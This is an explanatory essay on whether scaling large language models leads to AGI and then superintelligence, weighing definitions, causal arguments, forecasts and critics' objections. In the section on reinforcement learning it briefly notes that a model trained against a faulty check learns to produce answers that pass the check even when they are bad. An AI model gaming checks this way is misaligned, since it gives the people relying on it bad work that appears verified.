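# Whether Scaling Large Language Models Leads to AGI and Then to Superintelligence

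## The claimed path and what a causal link would be

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Over the past decade, developers have used steeply rising amounts of calculation, or compute, to train and run AI models, and the models have become far more capable. Many AI companies and forecasters extrapolate from this trend to a path with two links. The first link runs from LLMs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. The second runs from AGI to superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability in most domains.

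Critics doubt that scaling leads to AGI, that AGI leads to superintelligence, or both. Some add that the claim persists because it attracts money. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "scaling", "AGI" and "leads to" to mean quite different things.

### How developers build and run a language model

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After trillions of these predictions,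 the model continues documents very well. It is still a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and good answers.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times. An automatic check, such as a known answer or a suite of software tests, marks each attempt, and training makes the kind of steps that led to a pass more probable. People do not have to write out solutions, but they do have to supply a check, which is easy for a sorting program and hard for a business strategy.

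These later stages used to be a small addition to pretraining. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that over the last year these stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use.

When training ends, the developer freezes the model's parameters and puts it to use. The compute used to run the model is called inference compute, and adding more of it also improves performance. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, try a problem several ways, use a search engine or a calculator, or run as multiple copies that split up a job.

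### Two meanings of "scaling"

In the narrow sense, scaling means using more parameters, data and compute with the same training method. In the broad sense, it means investing more in the whole programme, including new training methods, inference compute and teams of agents. Most charts that people use to argue about AGI mix the two.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. The first two factors increase physical compute. The third comes from changes in method and accounts for about 45 percent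 of the growth on a logarithmic scale. So when a chart has effective compute on its horizontal axis, much of the growth along that axis comes from research on algorithms.

The broad sense of "scaling" can also include new inventions. According to Genewein and colleagues, there is fairly broad consensus that the present recipe (pretraining, fine-tuning and extra computation at the point of use) will not reach human-level AGI as it stands, and researchers are working to add what is missing, such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. They class such additions as evolutions of the current paradigm. If a lab added a working form of continual learning next year and got AGI, people who use "scaling" broadly would say that scaling did it, while people who use it narrowly would describe the same event as scaling falling short and an invention filling the gap.

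### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many of the proposed definitions come from the companies that sell the models, which ties each one to the features of a particular product. The best-known, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system qualifies depends on what "most" means and which work counts. If physical work such as nursing and plumbing counts, a model without a robot body fails, however clever it is. OpenAI's new principles give AGI less prominence than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

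Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace the argument with a measurement. They count a system as AGI when it equals or beats a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and adapted human tests to score AI systems. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, got 57 percent. The breakdown is more interesting than the totals. Mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to the full 10. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them, stood at 0 for both models. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two, it moved some abilities a long way and this one not at all. Hendrycks and colleagues warn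 against leaning on the total for that reason: a system with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. (The scores predate the models of 2026, and equal weights are a choice.)

Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar for AGI in one respect, defining it as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will be superhuman at many things, because current models already are.

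A fourth definition comes from a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. As Erika Johnson reports for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them), and they don't require perfection, a body or a human-like design, as people often do. They sort the evidence into rising tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, and the second includes olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving. Frontier LLMs meet both, so on this view AGI has arrived. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve either, and Chen and his co-authors see no reason to require it of a machine.

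Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus soon replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on tests, even many tests, does not establish such competence. They find current models brittle outside curated settings and dependent on people to frame tasks and correct mistakes.

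So the first link held in early 2026 under one definition and failed under another, though both sides were judging the same models. They could reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about the facts of scaling, although they also differ on how much benchmark results reveal. The pattern repeated in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because the early language models were already general, though not very intelligent. He treats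 generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman and still be narrow.

Forecasts also vary widely with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Adoption and cost explain part of that 69-year gap, but the difference in wording still matters.

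### What counts as superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define a superintelligence as an intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped the debate. The definition is most naturally read as a comparison with individual people.

Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with organisations. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the hypothetical experts from building an ASI to do the work. A system somewhat better than the best individual in every field might pass Bostrom's test but fail this one. But Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of running copies,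 so a large enough group of human-level systems could conceivably pass.

The choice of AGI definition matters most where the links join. The argument "LLMs become AGI, AGI becomes superintelligence, so LLMs lead to superintelligence" works only if AGI means the same thing both times. By the definition Chen and his co-authors use, the first link is already complete, but a system that wins olympiad medals and learns nothing after release may be a poor starting point for the second. The second link usually relies on AI that can do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from AGI and call it Recursive AI, a system that can carry out the entire AI research and development cycle and produce markedly better AI without human input. It could come before or after AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that some forecasters define AGI as the automation of AI research. That definition makes the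 second link look much stronger because it moves most of the difficulty into the first.

### What it takes to be a cause

"Leads to" is a causal phrase, and the most useful account of causation here is the interventionist one, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without disturbing the other influences on Y, would change Y. A barometer reliably falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. Pearl writes the difference as two probabilities. P(storm | needle low), the chance of a storm given that one sees a low needle, is high. P(storm | do(needle low)), the chance of a storm if one sets the needle low, is no higher than on any other day.

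For the first link, the matching question is how a model's abilities would change if its developer changed only the compute and kept the method, the kind of data and the engineering talent the same. A chart of AI progress over time cannot isolate this effect, because those other factors changed too. Genewein and colleagues describe unprecedented amounts of compute, researchers, funding and coordinated effort arriving together. Better models also lead to more compute, because they attract the investment that buys it.

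A small calculation shows how bad the problem is. Suppose that ability depends on compute and on the efficiency of methods like this:

ability = *a* × log(compute) + *b* × log(efficiency)

The compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which adds 0.60 to its base-10 logarithm. Efficiency grows about threefold, which adds 0.48. If some measure of ability rises by exactly one point a year, the record fits perfectly with *a* at 1.66 and *b* at zero, which credits compute with all of the gain. It fits equally well with *a* at zero and *b* at 2.10, which credits efficiency instead, or with any mixture in between. The real record is a little more informative than this simplified example, because trends fluctuate and labs have different mixtures of chips and ideas. But labs also run experiments that train a small model and a large one by the same method and compare them, and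 those results are stronger evidence than the trend.

Extra compute also has an indirect effect, because it lets researchers try more ideas, some of which become better methods. An experimenter who keeps the method fixed measures only the direct effect of compute, while one who lets methods respond measures the total effect. Scaling in the narrow sense is a claim about the direct effect. Scaling in the broad sense is closer to a claim about the total effect of money, and it could be true even if the direct effect of compute faded.

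The matching question for the second link is whether superintelligence would arrive sooner, or at all, if AI developers had an AGI but kept the same chips and human staff. Under the stricter definitions of AGI, nobody can run this experiment because nobody has an AGI. Evidence therefore has to come from partial versions, such as measuring how much today's models speed up the people who build their successors.

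### Four strengths of claim

Even with the words settled, "scaling leads to AGI" can mean at least four things.

*Scale contributes.* Raising compute, other things equal, raises ability. This is the weakest claim, and it can hold for some abilities and not others.

*Scale is necessary.* There will be no AGI without very large amounts of compute. This claim is always relative to known methods. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should be far more compact than today's models and learn from far less text. If someone built such a system, today's scale would be an expensive way to reach AGI but not a necessary one.

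*Scale is sufficient.* This is the claim that enough scale will produce AGI with no further major invention. Even a great deal of evidence that scale contributes to AGI would not establish it. Chess is the standard example. Faster computers play better chess, but Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search with more compute fails even there, and that the gains came from searching more cleverly.

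*Scale is sufficient soon.* Developers can get enough money, chips, electricity and data for the required scaling within the next few years. A person can accept that scale is sufficient in principle but reject this claim if they think the required amount is a million times more than developers can get.

The third and fourth claims depend heavily on whether "scaling" is meant in the narrow or the broad sense. It is a bold claim that narrow scaling is sufficient, and a plateau could refute it. The claim that broad scaling is sufficient can amount to saying that people will eventually succeed if they keep investing in whatever works, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against that.

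Slogans rarely come with a label, but most of them fit one of the four.

| Slogan | Claim it makes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Bigger models are better models" | Scale contributes | Which abilities improve, and how far |
| "No AGI without giant data centres" | Scale is necessary | Whether anything else is necessary too |
| "Scale is all you need" | Scale is sufficient | The date, and usually the sense of "scale" |
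| "Just follow the trend line: AGI in two years" | Scale is sufficient soon | Why the trend should end at AGI |
| "Scaling has hit a wall" | Scale no longer contributes much | Whether new methods would restart progress |
| "LLMs are a dead end" | Scale is not sufficient for LLMs | Whether LLMs could be one part of an AGI |

The last slogan causes a lot of needless argument. Supporters of scaling often answer it by pointing to the latest model, which is evidence that scale (in the broad sense) contributes, but most critics never denied that. Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters into two camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect present architectures, with more compute and some incremental improvement, to yield AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is a sound foundation but insufficient alone, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.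 Both camps can agree that scale contributes, but they disagree about whether it is sufficient, which Sarma and colleagues call "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They split this into two questions, whether the gains from scale will continue and whether the abilities that scale delivers are the ones general intelligence needs. The gains could continue indefinitely without producing those abilities.

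### Multiplying the links

The whole path from LLMs to AGI to superintelligence is less probable than either of its two steps. Suppose, for illustration, that LLMs have a 0.7 chance of becoming AGI, and that if they do, superintelligence has a 0.5 chance of following. The chance of the whole path is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Someone who accepts these numbers thinks neither step is unlikely, but should still conclude that the whole path probably won't happen.

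The second number has to be the chance of the rest happening if LLMs did become AGI, and a world in which they did is probably one where AI research was going well in general. Both numbers also have to use the same definition of AGI. Suppose a company adopts a weaker definition, under which AGI is already here. The first number rises from 0.7 to 1, but the machines haven't changed, so the chance of reaching superintelligence this way is still 0.35. The second number then has to fall from 0.5 to 0.35, because the step from AGI to superintelligence is now longer.

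The 0.35 covers only one path, so it isn't the total chance of superintelligence either. In the other 30 percent of cases, LLMs never become AGI, but superintelligence could still come from something else, such as a new architecture or a narrow AI research system that improves its successors without matching an educated adult across the full range of tasks. If the chance of superintelligence in those cases were 0.2 (another invented number), they would add 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, for a total of 0.41. Critics who refute the first link lower the odds of superintelligence but don't rule it out. If superintelligence did come by another route, that would not be evidence that scaling language models caused it.

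## The case that scaling leads all the way

Supporters of the path would put both of those illustrative numbers higher. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, discussed his forecast in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was 90 percent sure of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and he thought today's methods might be enough. The hypothesis behind this is older than ChatGPT and starts from a reading of AI's history.

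### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers plan each project as if the amount of compute were fixed, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the problem. This helps for a while, but the gains level off, and cruder methods that can use more compute overtake these programs.

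In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when search was combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton identifies search (trying many possibilities) and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

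These cases show which methods gain most from more compute, but not that language models are the right method. In each case, somebody first had to find a method that could use the extra compute. Sutton wanted agents that can discover things for themselves, rather than agents "which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing looks a lot like the second kind. According to Patel, who has interviewed him, Sutton is sceptical of LLMs.

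In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern extended the argument from AI's history to AGI. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which had much the same simple design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern saw this as one of the "blessings of scale", in which problems that seemed to need clever algorithms went away when the network, the data and the compute all grew.

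His *strong scaling hypothesis* is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasted this with a *weak scaling hypothesis*, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, that AGI requires researchers to find the right algorithm for each module and then scale it. Only under the strong hypothesis would scaling be enough without further major inventions.

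Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He counted the powers of ten in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and projected a similar jump over the next four years. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes such as tools and longer reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. The blogger Goedecke credits him with foreseeing the rush to build giant chip clusters, the importance of unhobbling and the continuation of scaling. These forecasts concern investment and engineering, and they could all come true without AGI arriving by 2027.

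### Why predicting text might produce intelligence

Gwern explains how guessing the next word might teach a network something deep by describing what it learns as its prediction error falls. The error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning vocabulary and spelling brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits, compared with about 0.7 for people.

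The later reductions in prediction error are tiny, but they require a model to learn much more. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit of error, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Having a woman in a story speak ten sentences after her death adds even less to the average. To eliminate these last errors, a model has to keep track of who is alive, what a freezer does to ice cream and what the guests at a dinner are plotting.

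Gwern argues that memorising is easier for a network at first, but the training text contains far more sums than a network can store, so a general procedure for addition eventually becomes the more efficient way to predict them. Small networks and those trained on narrow data never reach that point. Amodei recalls the same change between the first two GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at predicting it didn't help much with other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web text and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, a task it had never seen in that form.

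Some direct evidence suggests that learning to predict can produce an internal model of the world. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, describes an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internal state. Because Othello is a tiny game with exact rules, the experiment doesn't show how far this extends to human text.

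Gwern himself felt the argument was "too much like a magic trick". A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but nothing guarantees that training will produce anything close to one. Training might require more text than exists, or the network might use up its capacity on surface facts. He estimated that about a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut prediction error from 1.73 to 1.24. He thought this was still short of human level, and he said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do.

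Search is the other half of the mechanism. Genewein and colleagues describe learning as a search through possible models of the world and planning as a search through possible futures, so more compute allows more of both. Brute-force search still fails, but a pretrained network can narrow the search to a few promising steps, and the network and the search can then improve each other.

### How one stage makes the next trainable

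Reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, all the attempts get the same mark and training has nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, compared with 0.01 percent for a model that succeeds once in a million tries. So pretraining can make a task trainable while the model is still bad at it.

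Patel's believer argues that models can bootstrap, improving by learning from their own rare successes. Developers reward a model for the one attempt in a hundred that produces a working 500-line change to a program. Its success rate climbs to 10 in a hundred and then 90, and they move on to 1,000-line changes, which the improved model sometimes gets right. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved in a similar way at chess and Go. It used search to improve on its network's first guess at a move, then trained the network to guess the improved move directly, so the next search started from a better guess. Genewein and colleagues think developers could do something similar with language models by using compute to produce better answers and then training the next model on them.

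In 2023 Patel's sceptic could object that nobody had shown reinforcement learning adding to a language model's underlying abilities rather than drawing out those it already had. By early 2026 Amodei was reporting that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time in reinforcement learning, just as it does in pretraining.

This process still requires a person or program that can recognise success. A model can help judge its own work if it is better at spotting good answers than at producing them. But if the check is faulty, the model will learn to produce answers that pass it, even if they are bad. Amodei's "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" is about tasks that can't be checked, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is nearly sure the problem can be solved, because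 he already sees models generalise substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

### What Amodei means by scaling

In 2017 Amodei wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told Patel that he still believes it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter very little and about seven things matter a lot: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two that keep the calculation numerically stable.

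Only one of the seven ingredients is simply more compute, so the claim is that more compute will be enough if the other six are right. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) similarly argues that smooth scaling appeared only after researchers had solved the problems of objective, data and infrastructure well enough that these no longer held training back.

Current models lack some abilities, such as learning on the job, but Amodei suspects that they may not need it. Broad training gives a model more knowledge than any employee has, and the model can consider a million tokens of text at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He adds that critics have pointed to many barriers before, including meaning and reasoning, and that most of them disappeared as models grew. This is a reasonable argument from experience, but it doesn't prove that the next barrier will disappear too,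 and he acknowledges that some have been real.

Amodei's public statements grew stronger during 2026. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that scaling laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that another year or two would probably bring the country of geniuses. It described these laws as predicting general cognitive capability, although a scaling law normally describes only prediction error. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported drastically faster progress since about the summer and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This is a claim about scaling in the broad sense, since it credits the acceleration mostly to automated research, and a larger training run by the old method might not have produced the same acceleration.

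### Ten years of effective compute

This case is urgent because of a forecast that extends the effective-compute calculation by Genewein and colleagues ten years forward. Compounding each factor separately shows how much it contributes to the forecast.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 times | about 58 times |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5 times | about 9,500 times |
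| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | about 59,000 times |
| All three | 11.25 times | about 32 billion times |
| All three, rounded down | 10 times | 10 billion times |

With 10 billion times the effective compute, developers could run 10 billion copies of an AI for every copy that runs today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

The hardware factor is the most secure because it rests on six decades of data. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues use a factor of 3 per year but cite a recent estimate of 6, and over ten years that difference compounds to about a thousandfold.

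Growth in investment is the factor least likely to last. Amodei estimated the industry's 2026 construction at 10 to 15 gigawatts, at roughly $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, or $100 billion to $225 billion a year in total. If that spending grew 2.5-fold every year for ten years, it would rise about 9,500-fold, to at least $950 trillion a year. The whole world economy produces little more than $100 trillion a year. Unless AI makes the economy grow at an unprecedented rate, investment growth has to slow well before the decade is over.

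Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if investment stops growing. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of 4 a year, or about a million over ten years. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $244,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. This is a strong argument that today's abilities will become cheap, but a weaker one for AGI, because lower prices don't help with a task that no current model can do at any price.

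The big unknown is how far extra compute creates new abilities. If ability grew in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially too. If each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount of ability, ten years of tenfold annual growth would bring ten equal steps. Genewein and colleagues consider anything between these two outcomes possible.

Genewein and colleagues are more confident that scale could carry AGI to superintelligence. Once a human-level system exists, its owners could run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person, and they find it hard to argue that the result would not be superintelligence. They think the main question may be whether the world can keep scaling for long enough. They leave open how much near-identical models gain from working together, and copies that share a blind spot would all make the same mistakes.

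### If an idea is missing

Many critics think AGI needs a new paradigm, a basic method as different from LLMs as LLMs were from what came before. Scott Alexander accepts this for the sake of argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but replies that the need for one would delay AGI only a little.

He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The missing idea may therefore be no bigger than the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the typical wait for an equally big idea is nine years. For an idea as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it is sixteen years. He gives a 25 percent chance that these waits will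 be no longer than three and five years, respectively.

A standard form of the rule reproduces his figures. If the last such breakthrough came *T* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *T* / (*T* + *t*). With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, that is 0.75, so the chance of a breakthrough within three years is 25 percent. The same formula also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for a breakthrough as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. Alexander expects the real waits to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI will soon contribute to the research. However, a breakthrough as big as the transformer might not supply the particular idea that AGI lacks.

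He also argues that no leading laboratory will risk its money on something else while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, the laboratories will spend a few confused months trying out existing proposals, and then scaling will resume where it left off. The new method would also develop quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the data centres for that now exist.

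The first half of this argument weakens the second. If laboratories neglect alternatives as long as LLMs work, the alternatives will be immature when they are needed. New architectures may also take a long time to arrive. Patel's sceptic points out that LSTMs, the leading language networks before transformers, date from the 1990s, so the last big change took more than 20 years. But far fewer people were looking then, and Genewein and colleagues describe a large research community already working on continual learning and other gaps.

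Even if Alexander is right about the timing, his claim is about research investment, not LLMs. If LLMs stalled in 2028 and a different architecture reached AGI in 2030 on the same chips, the trend line would have given the right date, but making LLMs bigger would not have produced AGI. LLMs would have contributed indirectly, because their sales paid for the chips and the researchers. The distinction hardly matters for showing that AGI could come soon, which is Alexander's main aim, but it matters a great deal for judging whether scaling LLMs leads to AGI.

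Some people who expect superintelligence don't claim that LLMs will lead to it. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this "isn't clear". The book's warning rests on the AI field's record of overcoming obstacles, whether with LLMs or with something else.

### What supporters concede

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. They accept that models trained naively on their own output can plateau or even degenerate. To turn compute into new data, they propose the bootstrapping described above, simulations, and agents that learn by acting. They expect a shortage to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it.

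Amodei also admits to "a genuine puzzle" about learning. Models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees. He guesses that pretraining partly plays the role that evolution played for the brain, so comparing it with one person's childhood is unfair. He says he doesn't know the full answer but thinks it probably doesn't matter.

He worries more about money. Anthropic has to order compute a year or two ahead. If it bought $1 trillion worth a year for 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so it buys less than his technical forecast might seem to justify. He attributes this caution to uncertainty about how fast customers will adopt AI, and says he has much less doubt about the technology. He also accepts that returns to research spending are logarithmic, and that compute can't triple every year for long in an economy he expects to grow by 10 to 20 percent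 at best.

On the same figures, power demand starting at 10 to 15 gigawatts and tripling each year would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029, by Amodei's own rough arithmetic. That is more than half of the average electricity use of the United States. Genewein and colleagues add that as models grow, chips can spend more time moving data than calculating with it, which also limits scaling.

Developers or governments may also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announces that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A slowdown caused by such limits would not be evidence that scaling had stopped working.

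## The case that language models will not become AGI by scaling

Most critics of the claim that scaling leads to AGI accept that larger models are better. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). The word "just" limits his claim to scaling alone. Amodei could agree with that, because compute is only one of the seven ingredients on his list.

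People often conflate two conclusions about scaling. The weaker one is that more parameters, data and compute won't produce AGI unless the method changes too. The stronger one is that AGI will come from some other kind of system, and LLMs won't be an important part of it. LeCun, who has left Meta to build a different kind of system, is close to the stronger view. But a sound objection to current models may support only the weaker conclusion, because developers can sometimes add what the models lack.

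### No learning after release

A model's parameters do not change after release, so it does not learn from a year of conversations with customers. It can use what appeared earlier in a conversation, but it starts the next one from the same state. A new employee, by contrast, may be of little use in the first week but become indispensable within a year by learning on the job.

Sutton thinks the problem begins before release. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal against which to judge the results. If he is right, updating the parameters after release wouldn't help much, because an ordinary conversation rarely shows whether the model's answers were good. Sutton wants agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions for as long as they run. His criticism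 applies more to pretraining than to the later stages, since reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does provide a goal and feedback, although that learning also ends at release.

The obvious ways to let a language model keep learning as it works are difficult. If a developer keeps adjusting the model's parameters, it tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones, because the same parameters store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If the developer instead includes all the model's past work in its input, the computation grows steeply. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so *n* tokens need about *n*²/2 comparisons. An assistant that handles 50,000 tokens each working day accumulates 12 million in 240 days, and processing them takes 144 times as many comparisons as processing 1 million.

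Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this computation. A model can search an external store, or it can use a design such as Mamba or S4, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. External stores probably help more with facts than with skills such as surgery, which people can't master just by looking up notes on past operations.

More pretraining doesn't address the lack of continual learning, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on long-term memory storage in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. This is a strong objection to scaling the current method. To show that LLMs can't lead to AGI, a critic would also have to show that continual learning can't work on top of a pretrained model, which is much harder.

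### No model of the physical world

LeCun objects to what these models predict. A language model predicts the next word, and many video generators predict individual pixels, including details that nobody could foresee. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a summary and predicts the next summary, which leaves out unpredictable detail. A second system could use those predictions to simulate actions before taking them. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, a robot running a version called V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had never seen.

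In a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, argues that an agent that only reads or watches typically learns which things go together, while an agent that acts can test what causes what (AAAI, 2025). For example, watching a barometer shows that a low needle goes with storms, but pushing the needle down shows that it doesn't cause them. According to the report, having a body is sufficient for learning causes but not strictly necessary. Language models can already run small experiments inside computers, such as editing a program and rerunning its tests, but these teach them about software and very little about the physical world.

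The evidence on whether text prediction can build a world model is mixed. The Othello network formed an internal representation of the board. But *Transformer* also describes researchers who trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, then found that the networks' internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Such a network might navigate well but fail when a street is closed.

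LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If each step has a chance *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e*, the chance of an irrecoverable error at each step, is one in a thousand, a model completes 1,000 steps 37 percent of the time and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the model can't recover from its errors. A model that notices and repairs 99 percent of them has an effective *e* of one in 100,000, and it completes 10,000 steps about 90 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues cite the use of AI to port a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would have been impossible if the system's errors had simply accumulated.

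This result also weakens the broader suspicion among supporters of world models that LLMs struggle with long office tasks, as well as physical ones, because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect. The objection remains strong for robots. How much it matters for AGI depends on whether AGI is defined to include physical work.

### Slow learning on new problems

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, distinguishes skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and new experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, training on enough data can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent.

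Driving shows how much more practice an AI system can seem to need than a person. Transformer's article gives the example of its writer, who had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The comparison is unfair in some ways. A teenager has years of experience of seeing and moving before the first lesson, Waymo needs a better driver than one who has just passed a test, and its system isn't a language model. Still, few people would attribute the whole gap to those differences.

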